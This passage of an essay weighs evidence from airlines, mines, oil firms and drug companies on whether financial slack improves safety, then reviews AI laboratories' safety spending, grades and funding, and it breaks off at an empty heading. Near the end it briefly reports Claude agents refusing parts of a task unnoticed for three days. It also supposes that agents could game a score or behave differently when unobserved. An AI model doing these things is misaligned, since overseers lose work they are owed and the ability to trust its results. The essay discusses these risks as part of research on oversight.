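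In a passage that Gilje quotes, Jensen and Meckling pointed out that managers have a reason to resist the temptation, because those who cheat their backers will find it harder to raise money later. Laboratories raise money often, so they ought to care about this. But a laboratory that expects to close within a month has little use for a good reputation, and investors may mind a careless release less than a loss.

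### Why a threatened organisation might stick to its habits

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that when people are under threat, they take in less information and control moves to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push an organisation towards whatever it already does best.

According to threat rigidity theory, a company in trouble sticks to its habits, so it should be unlikely to stake everything on a new and risky project. People often treat threat rigidity as the opposite of gambling for resurrection for this reason, but it can still be dangerous if the habits are risky. If a laboratory normally releases a model every few months, its rigid response to a cash crisis would be to release the next one on schedule. A warning from the safety team is also less likely to stop the executives if two or three of them make all the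 decisions and hear less from everyone else.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than 40 years later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the research since then and still asked researchers to clarify which threats make organisations rigid, and under what conditions.

*Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999), which applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, describes a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. Running out of money fits that description, and so does a rival's better AI model. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether more money would make a laboratory less rigid, because it would still face the threat from its rival.

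### Do airlines crash more when they lose money?

Airlines are a good place to look for skimping, because a crash is hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared their accident rates with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs, but before interest and tax) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing cause and effect, because an accident lowers profits in the year it happens. Rose also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

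When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, it had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This difference is about as large as the improvement from one year of general progress in aviation, since the accident rate fell by about 7% a year in a version of the model with a steady trend over time.

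The estimate isn't very precise. The coefficient is −0.969 with a standard error of 0.537, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It became larger in magnitude and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the result comes from some airlines having good managers who both make money and avoid crashes.

The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. Among the 15 smallest, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2–3% fewer accidents. Among the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, profits made no clear difference. Accidents are so rare that Rose couldn't rule out an equal effect at every size. She therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazards that don't end in injury or serious damage. In data on 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, an extra point of margin went with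 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while large ones reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines can fail to report incidents, and a careful airline may report more of them.

Rose suggested that large airlines could raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, supervised them more closely. She couldn't tell from her data which explanation was right.

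Rose also tested working capital, which is closer to a runway than profit is. It is a company's cash and other short-term assets minus what it soon has to pay. After she allowed for profits, medium-sized airlines with more working capital reported fewer incidents, but small and large airlines with more of it reported more. She found this hard to explain. The result is a reason not to assume that having money in the bank has the same effect as being profitable.

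In a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent results. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

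If that is right, airlines close to their target are the most dangerous. Their managers can reach it by cutting back slightly on safety, while those far above it don't need to and those far below it would still fall short. Madsen doubted that anyone makes this trade consciously. Rose and Madsen studied mostly different decades and different sets of airlines, and a straight-line relationship like the one Rose estimated can't show a pattern that changes direction. Madsen's result doesn't overturn Rose's, but it makes it harder to believe that safety improves steadily as money becomes more plentiful.

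Madsen's pattern also suggests that a laboratory can face financial pressure even when its survival is not at risk. A laboratory with years of cash could skimp on testing because it is slightly short of the revenue it promised for the quarter.

Struggling airlines still invest in some kinds of safety. Gaba and Greve, researchers at the business school INSEAD, studied when airlines replace aircraft. According to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, airlines with disappointing profits were more likely to replace aircraft to improve safety, while prosperous ones reacted less because they could survive a scandal. Gaba and Greve accept the evidence that safety records get worse when margins are low, and they don't conclude that less profitable airlines are safer overall.

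The two findings can both be true because senior executives choose which aircraft to buy and know that their choice affects safety, while lower-level staff make many smaller decisions about maintenance and training that fewer people notice. A laboratory short of cash might likewise cancel an obviously dangerous release but run fewer tests on all the others.

### Injuries in factories and mines

The airline evidence covers only one industry, and most airlines had accidents only once or twice a year. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) uses far more data. It combines official US records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 listed companies, covering about 25,000 factories, warehouses, shops and other workplaces.

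The first test compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, relative to the average. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

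Companies with more cash had fewer injuries in a simple comparison, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. Together with Rose's results on working capital, this casts doubt on the idea that a large bank balance makes a company careful.

Debt and injuries could still rise together for some other reason, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash flow without directly affecting safety. They found three, and compared workplaces whose owners were exposed to each event with similar ones whose owners weren't. To make the results comparable, they scaled them to a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, or about 15% of a company's assets.

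| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tax cut on foreign profits brought home after 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

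The scaling makes the effects look larger than any Cohn and Wardlaw observed. The tax cut was worth only about 28% of a standard deviation in cash flow, so injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2.4%. The 11.9% figure for the credit crisis doesn't quite match the paper's coefficient, which implies about 9%.

Each comparison has a weakness. In the credit crisis, the affected workplaces differed from the others, and their injury rates were already on a different trend. Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies, were exposed to the oil price. The tax cut is the cleanest of the three, but its estimate loses statistical significance in one version that matches workplaces within the same industry. The case for a real effect is that all three comparisons found one in the same direction, and few other explanations would fit all of them. Cohn and Wardlaw also found a stronger effect in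 companies with more debt in the two events where they tested this.

One explanation for why safety suffers is that its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. A manager who cuts the training budget saves money this year, while any extra injuries come later and could have happened anyway. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Investigators partly blamed managers' decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was enormous and profitable at the time, so even a rich company can underspend on safety.

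Companies often get more money because their products have become more valuable, and this can make safety worse. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a metal rises, a mine earns more from each tonne, so it has more money for safety. But it also loses more in sales for each hour it stops work for repairs or training.

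Charles and colleagues found that higher prices for mines' output substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. Injuries fell when mines received more cash without their output becoming more valuable. Extra cash therefore helped, but the chance to earn more generally had a larger effect.

This study is probably the closest of these to the disagreement about AI. Investors fund laboratories because they expect AI to be very valuable, and the same expectation makes every month of delay more expensive. A laboratory that raises $20bn in a boom is more like a copper mine after the price of copper has doubled than a mine that has received a tax refund.

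### Good behaviour paid for by shareholders

In 2012, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman reported that the internet bubble of the late 1990s made some companies behave better. Companies that had struggled to raise money could suddenly do so, and their social responsibility scores rose for a while compared with those of companies that had never struggled.

This supports the idea that companies with slack fund things that poorer companies would drop. But responsibility scores cover things like charity and the treatment of staff, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. The effect was also temporary, as one would expect if it depended on the bubble.

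*Do Managers Do Good With Other People's Money?*, a later paper by Cheng, Hong and Shue, suggests a less flattering explanation for this result, which is that managers do good partly because they are spending shareholders' money. A 2003 cut in American dividend taxes made owning shares more rewarding. Managers with a moderate stake in their company then had more of their own money to lose from unprofitable spending, and their companies cut back on good works more than others did. The paper also compares companies where shareholders narrowly passed proposals to supervise managers more closely with companies where such proposals narrowly failed. Responsibility scores grew more slowly where the proposals passed.

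Shareholders might object to managers who do good at their expense, but the public has less reason to, because someone has to fund the safety research that no customer will pay for. The more practical worry is that this spending may not last. If managers can fund safety only while shareholders aren't paying much attention, a laboratory might spend less on it after listing on the stock market, even if the listing makes it much richer.

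### Do companies near bankruptcy place bigger bets?

None of those studies shows companies gambling. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tests for it among American oil and gas companies, which have to report how much they spend on two kinds of drilling. Companies drill exploratory wells to find new oil and development wells to tap fields they already know about. In Gilje's 2015 draft, which covers 184 companies between 1997 and 2010, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. A few exploratory wells paid off many times over, and drilling one takes only a month to a few months. A company in trouble could therefore hope that a lucky well would save it in time, so this industry is a better place than most to look for gambling.

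On average, companies put 32% of their investment into the riskier kind. When debt was one standard deviation higher, that share was 8.5% lower, or about 29%. It was 21.6% lower among the quarter of observations with the most debt. Companies also became more careful in the years before they declared bankruptcy.

A company might have borrowed more because it planned to take fewer risks, so Gilje used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which hurt some companies more than others because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit group, and from 4% to 18% in a comparison group with similar initial debts. The harder-hit companies cut their risky drilling by more than the comparison group did.

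So companies with almost an even chance of failing became less inclined to take risks, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The cuts were largest among companies that owed money to banks, had to repay it soon, or had agreed to strict covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. A company that breaks a covenant usually has to renegotiate with the lender. None of the loans mentioned exploration, but the companies seem to have cut risky drilling partly because they knew their banks were monitoring them.

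Other researchers have found companies gambling where lenders had less control. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied industrial companies hit by hurricanes. Companies in moderate financial trouble responded by investing in riskier and less valuable lines of business, but those in severe trouble didn't, because they had broken their debt covenants and their creditors had taken more control. Chen and Duchin describe the overall evidence as mixed. The studies they list as finding gambling include one on start-ups whose venture funding included money borrowed from the government. Start-ups resemble young AI laboratories more than oil companies do.

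A lender who stops a company from gambling may still make it less safe. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workplace injuries and illnesses become more common after a company breaks a loan covenant and its creditors step in, because the creditors press it to cut costs. Lenders care about getting their money back, and a worker's broken arm rarely threatens that the way an unsuccessful oil well does.

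Oil companies that drilled fewer risky wells weren't necessarily safer. A dry well costs money but doesn't usually hurt anyone, and Gilje didn't measure injuries or spills. His results are good evidence that a shortage of money doesn't always lead to desperate bets, but they are little help in predicting whether a poor laboratory would test its models properly.

### Drug companies with too much money

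Plentiful money can also let managers continue projects they should drop. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. A new drug goes through three phases of trials. The first mainly tests whether people can tolerate it, the second tests for signs that it works, and the third tests it on many more patients.

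Young companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2 clinical trials. Their drugs then produced much weaker results in phase 2 and were less likely to reach phase 3. This suggests that the young companies were pushing ahead with drugs that an established company would have abandoned.

The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein think managers didn't want to give up their only promising drug because the company might not survive without it. A manager with ten drugs in development can drop the worst one. Cash makes it easier to postpone the decision, because the company doesn't have to ask investors for money to continue.

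Another possible explanation is that investors gave more money to the companies with the most exciting drugs, which could also be the most likely to disappoint. A weak drug isn't necessarily dangerous, although its patients go through a trial with little chance of benefit. Regulators also had to approve each drug before it could go on sale, so the companies wasted money without necessarily putting the wider public at risk.

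Cash clearly helps an AI laboratory that needs three months to fix a fault in a model, which is the case that the usual argument for a long runway relies on. But some models may have faults that nobody knows how to fix, and then the safe decision is to scrap the model. Google could do that and still have its other businesses. Among companies with only one product, one with $8bn could find it harder than one with no money, which would have to convince a sceptical investor that the model was worth saving.

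### How far the comparison with AI goes

The strongest evidence suggests that companies short of money skimp a little more on safety. Taken literally, the results imply that a large increase in profits or cash flow would improve safety by around 7–12%. For a laboratory whose next model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, that would reduce the chance to about 4.5%. This reduction is worth having, but it wouldn't change many people's opinion of the race.

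That reading of the results is too literal, because they describe ordinary differences between ordinary companies, and raising more than $100bn in a few days is well outside that range. If the effect is largest for companies close to failure, as the gambling example implies, the averages could also hide a much larger effect on those few companies. Rose's findings on small airlines are some evidence of this, though even the smallest companies in her study were large for the industry.

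Whether the airline results apply to the leading AI laboratories depends on why profits didn't seem to affect safety at the largest airlines. If those airlines could always raise more money, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in the same position, and more money should make little difference to how careful they are. If the FAA kept the airlines safe in bad years, frontier laboratories might respond to a shortage of money more like the small airlines did, because no regulator inspects their work as closely.

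Airlines, passengers and insurers can all recognise a crash, so when airlines skimp on maintenance, somebody can eventually count the accidents. But an AI laboratory could cut back on testing whether its models deceive people or help with biological weapons and see no bad results for years, either because nothing was wrong or because nobody had noticed yet. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies cut safety because its benefits are slow and hard to measure. If so, safety work at AI laboratories ought to be even easier to cut.

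The companies in these studies also paid for many of their own mistakes. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury cost a company roughly $99,000 in lost production, higher wages and similar costs, though they warn against relying much on the exact figure. Companies therefore had a financial reason to prevent injuries, but some lacked the money to act on it. More money can fix that, but it does less when the company would bear only a small part of the harm, as in a catastrophe that hurts mostly outsiders.

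No airline expected a month's lead over its rivals to win it the whole industry. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because critics think money can't remove the fear of being overtaken. The closest evidence comes from mines, where a high metal price brings in extra cash but also rewards speed, and the reward for speed outweighed the benefit of the cash. However, a mine that stops for a week can still sell its copper afterwards, while a laboratory that stops may lose its customers.

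Bank loans and covenants seem to have helped keep oil companies from gambling. An AI laboratory funded by shareholders may have neither, so the evidence from oil companies is less reassuring for AI than it first appears. But such a laboratory also has less of the debt that makes gambling attractive. Without a study of companies funded by shares, it is hard to say which difference matters more. The answer is probably most important for young laboratories with one idea, no revenue and a few months of cash.

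## What the money has paid for in safety teams and outside research

Some AI laboratories have been rich for several years, so there is some evidence of whether they spend spare money on safety, but it is patchy because laboratories publish very little about their safety budgets. The few figures they do publish are easy to misread, since a company can spend much more on safety while safety becomes a smaller share of its work.

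### Why the amount can rise while the share falls

Suppose a laboratory has a budget of $1bn and spends 10% of it on safety. A few years later its budget is ten times as large, and it spends 4% on safety.

| | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole budget | $1bn | $10bn | 10 times |
| Safety | $100m | $400m | 4 times |
| Everything else | $900m | $9.6bn | 10.7 times |

The laboratory could truthfully say that it had quadrupled its safety spending, even though it had cut safety's share of total spending by more than half.

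The amount spent on safety matters more than the share for work that costs about the same at a laboratory of any size, such as guarding one set of model files against theft. The share matters more when the work grows with everything else the laboratory does. If researchers train ten times as many models and the safety team can test only four times as many, more models go untested. Economists also make different assumptions about which matters. Jensen and colleagues model safety as depending on the amount of computing power, while Gan models it as depending on the share.

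### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. OpenAI wasn't short of money at the time, since Microsoft had agreed that January to invest a reported $10bn.

The promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added chips. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, 20% would be 2,000. If it had 100,000 two years later, those 2,000 would be only 2%. The terms were also vague. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. At 5%, the team would get the equivalent of 500 chips a year, or 0.5% of the later total.

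Even so, OpenAI seems never to have kept the promise. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to the promised 20%. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. A second Fortune article that August named eight more safety researchers who had left.

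A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a summary on daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary doesn't make clear what total the percentage refers to. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled since the promise, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, which would satisfy the "5% a year" reading.

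OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety research across the company over several years. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much computing power any of its safety work received.

This episode fits poorly with the idea that slack leads to more safety work. OpenAI had money and had made a public promise, but chips were scarce and other teams wanted them. Slack is supposed to resolve such conflicts, so either OpenAI had too few spare chips or its leaders preferred to use them elsewhere. Still, a poorer OpenAI might never have made the promise, and the Superalignment team did get some computing power for research that no customer was paying for.

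### What laboratories disclose now

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In one week that July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic also said that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

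Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93bn of computing power for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and the two categories match, safety's share of that was about $356m.

In the first half of 2025, the equivalent total was about $1.2bn. Anthropic would have had to devote about 30% of it to safety to match the 2026 amount, which seems unlikely, so its spending on safety computing has probably risen a lot. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure for an earlier year, so it is unknown whether safety's share of the total has risen or fallen.

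Anthropic could apparently have afforded much more safety computing. It held about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $356m is less than 0.3% of that. Anthropic has promised suppliers far more than $131bn over the coming years, so the cash isn't all spare, but doubling the safety computing would still have made little difference to its finances.

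Chips were probably a tighter limit than money. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. In an earlier draft, it said that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More money eases the chip shortage only once new chips arrive.

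The same draft gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but it doesn't seem to have said how many work on safety. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to publish its safety headcount, its safety budget or a computing share like Anthropic's. This rules out the obvious test of the slack argument, which is to track each laboratory's safety share before and after it raises money.

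Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to get better figures. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of every job it runs, then publish the totals by category. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a laboratory had cut capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, as in their example. But if the error is 6 percentage points, it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Outsiders could verify a slowdown much more easily than an increase in safety spending.

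### Do richer companies get better safety grades?

Without spending figures, the nearest substitute is an outside assessment of what each company does. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest coverage. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026.

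The table shows each company's grades alongside its financial resources. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI come from SAN's reporting before Anthropic's listing. SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and its valuation comes from the Indian Express.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score | Means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Worth $965bn in May 2026 |
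| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Worth $852bn |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Owned by Alphabet |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Large and profitable |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Young Chinese company |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Part of the Alibaba group |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Owned by SpaceX, worth $1.77tn at its June listing |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Founded by a Chinese hedge fund |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | French start-up |

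If we count Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral as the poorer companies, they average 0.56 and the six richer ones average 1.63. This gap appears to support the view that money helps, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which both have access to enormous sums, is about twice as large. Three of the richer companies, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, average only 0.95.

xAI came only seventh despite its rich parent, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A team of fifty researchers who each cost $1m a year would cost $50m, or less than 0.1% of the $75bn that SpaceX's share sale raised, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The sale came just after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, but SpaceX could hardly have been unable to pay for such a team before it.

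Investors put record sums into AI between the two editions of the index. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a worse grade, three got the same one, and only Meta improved. However, the index isn't very precise, and a company can lose marks without cutting its safety work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and the reviewers criticised them for it.

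Many of the steps that would raise a company's grade are also cheap. The Future of Life Institute tells several companies to publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and says its suggestions need "relatively modest effort". A company without a whistleblower policy can probably afford to write one. The grades may therefore reflect how much each company's managers care about safety, or which country's laws they have to follow, more than what the company can afford.

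Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. The top three are rich, American or American-owned, close to the frontier and under heavy public scrutiny, and any of those could account for their grades. One rich company with a poor grade is enough to show that wealth alone doesn't produce a good one, but we can't tell from the ranking whether Anthropic would have scored lower with less money.

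### Money for researchers outside the laboratories

Laboratories also pay outsiders for safety work. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10m of grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, including one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. This was a substantial sum for a small academic field, but about a thousandth of what Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest in OpenAI that year.

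A year later, Anthropic started a fellowship that offered ten to fifteen people six months of safety research. Each fellow would get $2,100 a week to live on and about $10,000 a month for computing and other costs. Fifteen fellows would cost less than $2m, so a laboratory doesn't need anything like $100bn to run such a programme. Programmes like this can be valuable out of proportion to their cost, because they train people whom laboratories and universities later hire.

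Larger commitments have come since, though mostly for other purposes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, promised $25bn for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but didn't say how much would go to AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200m to studying AI's effects on work and the economy, which is useful but doesn't help anyone tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Anthropic (2026) also lists a $10m commitment to AI research in Canada.

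Anthropic's largest commitment is in shares. In October 2026 it proposed putting 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports. At the May valuation of $965bn, that stake would be worth about $48bn. The company's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of its employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Altogether, roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes.

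Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the Public Benefit Fund needs shareholders' approval and that Anthropic has yet to explain who will run it. Its suggested uses include gifts to charities, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Safety research isn't among them, although a gift to a charity could pay for it. Even if only 1% of the fund's $48bn went to outside safety research, that would be $480m, many times the size of either of the early programmes.

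Independent researchers might still hesitate to take the money. A group that depends on grants from Anthropic or its employees may find it hard to publish something that damages Anthropic. Outside testing has a similar problem, because the laboratory chooses the testers and decides what they can see. The safety index nonetheless ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it works with a wide range of external testers. Extra money probably helps here, since a laboratory that pays for a dozen kinds of test is likely to find more problems than a laboratory that pays for two.

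### What a fall in AI shares would do to safety funding

In 2024, Benjamin Todd argued that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for safety research outside the laboratories, because many of the field's donors owned AI shares. Good Ventures, one of the largest, still held shares in Meta as far as he knew, and others had stakes in Anthropic. AI shares would also probably fall at the same time as other speculative investments, so a donor could lose half their wealth at once.

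Todd thought this was quite likely at some point. The chip maker Nvidia had lost more than half its value in both 2018 and 2022. He estimated from the price of options on its shares that it had about a 15% chance of doing so again within a year. One reader calculated the chance another way and got about 5%.

He also saw a reason not to worry too much. If AI shares fall because progress has slowed, safety researchers have more time, so they lose funding when they need it less urgently. If progress speeds up, the shares rise and donors have more to give. This works only if share prices track AI progress. A crash caused by a recession or a rise in interest rates would cut grants without slowing AI much.

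The sums have since grown much larger. After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, each of its seven founders held shares worth more than $20bn, according to NPR. Eighty per cent of their combined stakes would be worth at least $112bn, and a 50% fall in the share price would remove $56bn of that. The Public Benefit Fund would be even more sensitive to a rise, because it could receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares, if the board agrees, for each 50% increase in the company's value. If that value rose by half from $965bn, the fund's stake would grow from 5%, worth about $48bn, to 7%, worth about $101bn.

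Staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and any money donated from those sales is safe from a crash. Most of the rest still depends on one company's share price.

Selling sooner would make the funding safer, but Todd pointed out that it would also give up most of the gains if AI transforms the economy, which is when donors might need the money most. Some readers also objected that people who own AI shares may be reluctant to support anything that lowers their value. If an AI boom pays for most independent safety research, that research will be well funded, but its donors could lose billions if governments take its more alarming results seriously.

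### The cuts to ethics teams in 2022 and 2023

If companies fund safety work with spare money, we would expect them to cut that work when money is tight. Several technology companies did cut AI ethics or user safety teams in 2022 and 2023, but some of them were making huge profits at the time.

- **Meta** disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, in September 2022. It made a profit of about $23bn that year, but its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value.
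- **Microsoft** got rid of its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. It had earned more than $70bn in its previous financial year and was investing heavily in OpenAI. It kept a separate office that wrote the company's rules on responsible AI.
- **Twitter** dismissed its team studying the ethics of machine learning in November 2022, along with about half of all its staff. Elon Musk had just bought the company, which was losing money and had taken on about $13bn of debt to pay for the purchase.

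Only Twitter was clearly under pressure to survive, and Musk disliked much of the work he cut there, so he might have cut it even if the company had had plenty of money. Microsoft and Meta could easily have afforded to keep their teams, but their growth had slowed and investors wanted them to spend less. This resembles Madsen's finding that airlines have more accidents when their profits are close to target than when they are far below it.

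These teams mostly dealt with problems like bias and harassment, and a company might treat work on catastrophic risks differently. Meta also said it would continue some of the work elsewhere in the company. Even so, the cuts suggest that how much money a lab has is a poor guide to whether its safety team will survive a bad year. Anthropic may have enough money to keep every safety researcher through a long slump, but it now has shareholders who could ask it to cut some of them.

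### Can laboratories now buy safety research with computing power?

Hiring good safety researchers takes time, even for a rich laboratory. In an emergency, a laboratory can reassign existing staff, as Anthropic did when it transferred engineers to security in August 2026, but this takes them away from other work. If AI systems could do safety research, a laboratory could turn money into research almost as quickly as it could rent chips.

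Anthropic published a test of this in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the target. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. For example, if the starting score had been 60% and the target 90%, the agents would have reached about 89% and the researchers about 67%.

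The agents' experiment cost $18,000. If each researcher costs Anthropic $500,000 a year, the two researchers cost about $19,000 for the week, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money. Anthropic may have spent $356m on computing for safety in half a year, which would pay for almost 20,000 such experiments.

The agents could measure their progress on this problem with a score, but many of the most important questions have no score, and nobody has 20,000 safety problems as convenient as this one. No simple number can measure whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it knows that nobody is checking. An agent working towards a score may also find a way to raise it without solving the underlying problem.

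The same agents can also work on making models more capable, and Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is giving them a growing share of that work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore want laboratories to track whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research.

Anthropic has published a figure that might help, but news reports disagree about what it means. Soni reports that safety work used 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI, double its 6% share of all research computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says instead that research carried out by AI used 12% of all research computing, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. If Soni is right, automation was shifting Anthropic's research towards safety that week,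 though most of the computing still went to other work.

People also have to check what the agents do. According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report that Claude agents had refused to do parts of a task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Nine agents working for three days do more than 600 hours of work, so a laboratory that buys much more research this way will also need to hire people, or build reliable tools, to review it.

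## The obligations that come with the money

A laboratory that can't fund itself has to offer investors something in return, such as control of the company, the right to sell its technology or a promise of rapid growth. Its managers are still bound by the deal long after the shortage of money has passed.

### What OpenAI gave up for money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that depended on donations. By 2017 its founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected donors to give, so they discussed setting up a company that could sell shares.

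Emails from those discussions became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, later sued OpenAI, and each side released messages that helped its case. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, objected that this could give him sole control of AGI. Musk stopped his funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime.

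So OpenAI turned down a bad bargain while it was struggling to pay its staff, but it still needed the money. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before their profits.

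Four months later, Microsoft invested $1bn. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. OpenAI launched its first commercial product less than a year later, partly to fund its research, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap on profits and agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services.

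### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

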